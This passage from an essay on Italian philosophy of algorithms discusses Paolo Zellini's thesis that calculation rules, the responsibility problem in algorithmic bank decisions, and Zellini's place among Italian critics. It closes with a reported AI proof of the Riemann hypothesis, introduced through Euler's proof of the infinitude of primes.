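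No imperfect program can equalise all three figures when the groups reoffend at different rates. Someone has to choose which kind of equality to give up, and Mattia Galeotti argues in the same issue that the choice depends on what one takes discrimination to be. Marziali notes that Pasquinelli openly challenges the best-known version of this approach, the "social construction of technology", which concentrates on users and other relevant groups. Pasquinelli's historical method is meant to uncover the larger economic forces behind these groups. Still, he and the sociologists agree that people shaped the algorithm before it affected anyone else.

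### Who answers for a calculation

These accounts suggest an objection to Zellini, which is that saying calculation rules leaves no particular person or institution in charge. A borrower can complain to a bank, sue it, or vote for a party that promises to regulate it, but has no such recourse against calculation. Attributing power to calculation can even help the bank, because its manager can say that the computer decided. Pasquinelli insists that machines always compute "for someone else", and lists institutions, markets, industries and armies. Vincenzo Pallara (2022), who approaches algorithms through the Italian Marxist tradition, warns that the concept risks becoming a metaphysical chimera, and ties it to post-industrial capitalism.

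Zellini's best reply is that changing the owner need not change the decision. If a public authority takes over the bank and keeps the cut-off score, the clerk still has to refuse the woman who has paid her rent for twenty years but never borrowed. The programmer wrote what the bank requested, the clerk applied it and the manager relied on both, so they all followed instructions without making a judgment about her. On this view, the prescriptive form of algorithms explains how responsibility gets lost, and a critic who looks only for the owner will miss it.

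The sociologists give Zellini some support. Chiara Visentin, whom Campo and colleagues quote, compares algorithms with bureaucracy. People who face an official can, at least in principle, learn the rule and dispute it, but an algorithmic system can allow only the programmed options. For example, an online form may have no box for the applicant's situation and still refuse to proceed until one is ticked. This power works through structure, much as Zellini describes.

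But suppose a second bank uses the same formula and allows its clerks to overrule it. Its customers face the same algorithm under a much milder regime, because the directors, who are identifiable people, decided to allow exceptions. So the reply rescues only part of the thesis. Zellini can still say that directors find it easy to forbid exceptions because a computed answer has a standing that a clerk's opinion lacks. Campo and colleagues allow for such a claim when they distinguish the power of algorithms as working code from the power of the *idea* of the algorithm in public discussion. Zellini's history suggests where that idea got its prestige. How much the prestige matters in an actual bank is an empirical question, which one could study, for instance, by comparing how often officials depart from a score with how often they depart from a colleague's advice.

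### Zellini's place in the Italian debate

Few of these writers use Zellini, and the two who clearly do draw on different parts of his work. Pasquinelli uses the material on the altar but not the philosophy of number, while Mezza leaves out the altar and uses the idea of the despotism of instructions. Neither writer's argument depends on premise 1, the premise closest to Zellini's professional knowledge.

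Elsewhere, critics mostly do not discuss Zellini. In *Algoritmo*, Igor Pelgreffi, Ubaldo Fadini and Massimiliano Badino (2022) introduce an issue of the philosophy journal *Lo Sguardo* that includes Pallara's article and a section on the history of the concept. In their survey of the field, they name Luciano Floridi, Antoinette Rouvroy, Paolo Benanti and Bernard Stiegler. They trace the algorithm back through Turing, Babbage and Leibniz and mention excursions into Greek and medieval thought. Zellini has written at length about the Greek part, but he does not appear in the survey or the table of contents, though individual articles may cite him.

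Zellini is also absent from the introduction by Campo and colleagues and from Demichelis's list of philosophers of technique, which includes Ellul. One likely reason is that these writers draw on Marx, Heidegger and the Frankfurt School, while Zellini draws on Vedic manuals and error estimates.

Italian mathematicians have meanwhile had a more immediate reason to think about what machines can establish. Alessandro Zaccagnini, in *L'IA dimostra la Congettura di Riemann* (December 2026), reports AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that the function's infinitely many zeros in a certain strip of the plane all lie on the strip's middle line. Computers had already checked more than twelve trillion of these zeros without finding an exception, but mathematicians did not accept this as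 settling the question.

Zaccagnini prepares his readers for the result with a much older proof, Leonhard Euler's argument that there are infinitely many primes. If 2 and 3 were the only primes, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... could never exceed 3. It passes 3 at the eleventh term, so there must be another prime. Any finite list of primes would likewise limit the sum, but the sum grows without limit, so no finite list can be complete. Someone who only computed primes one after another would never know whether the next was the last.

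Zaccagnini starts with Euler and with Riemann's short paper, and leaves the precise formulas for an appendix. Zellini thinks people should explain a difficult theory this way, by going back to where it began, though Zaccagnini isn't answering him.
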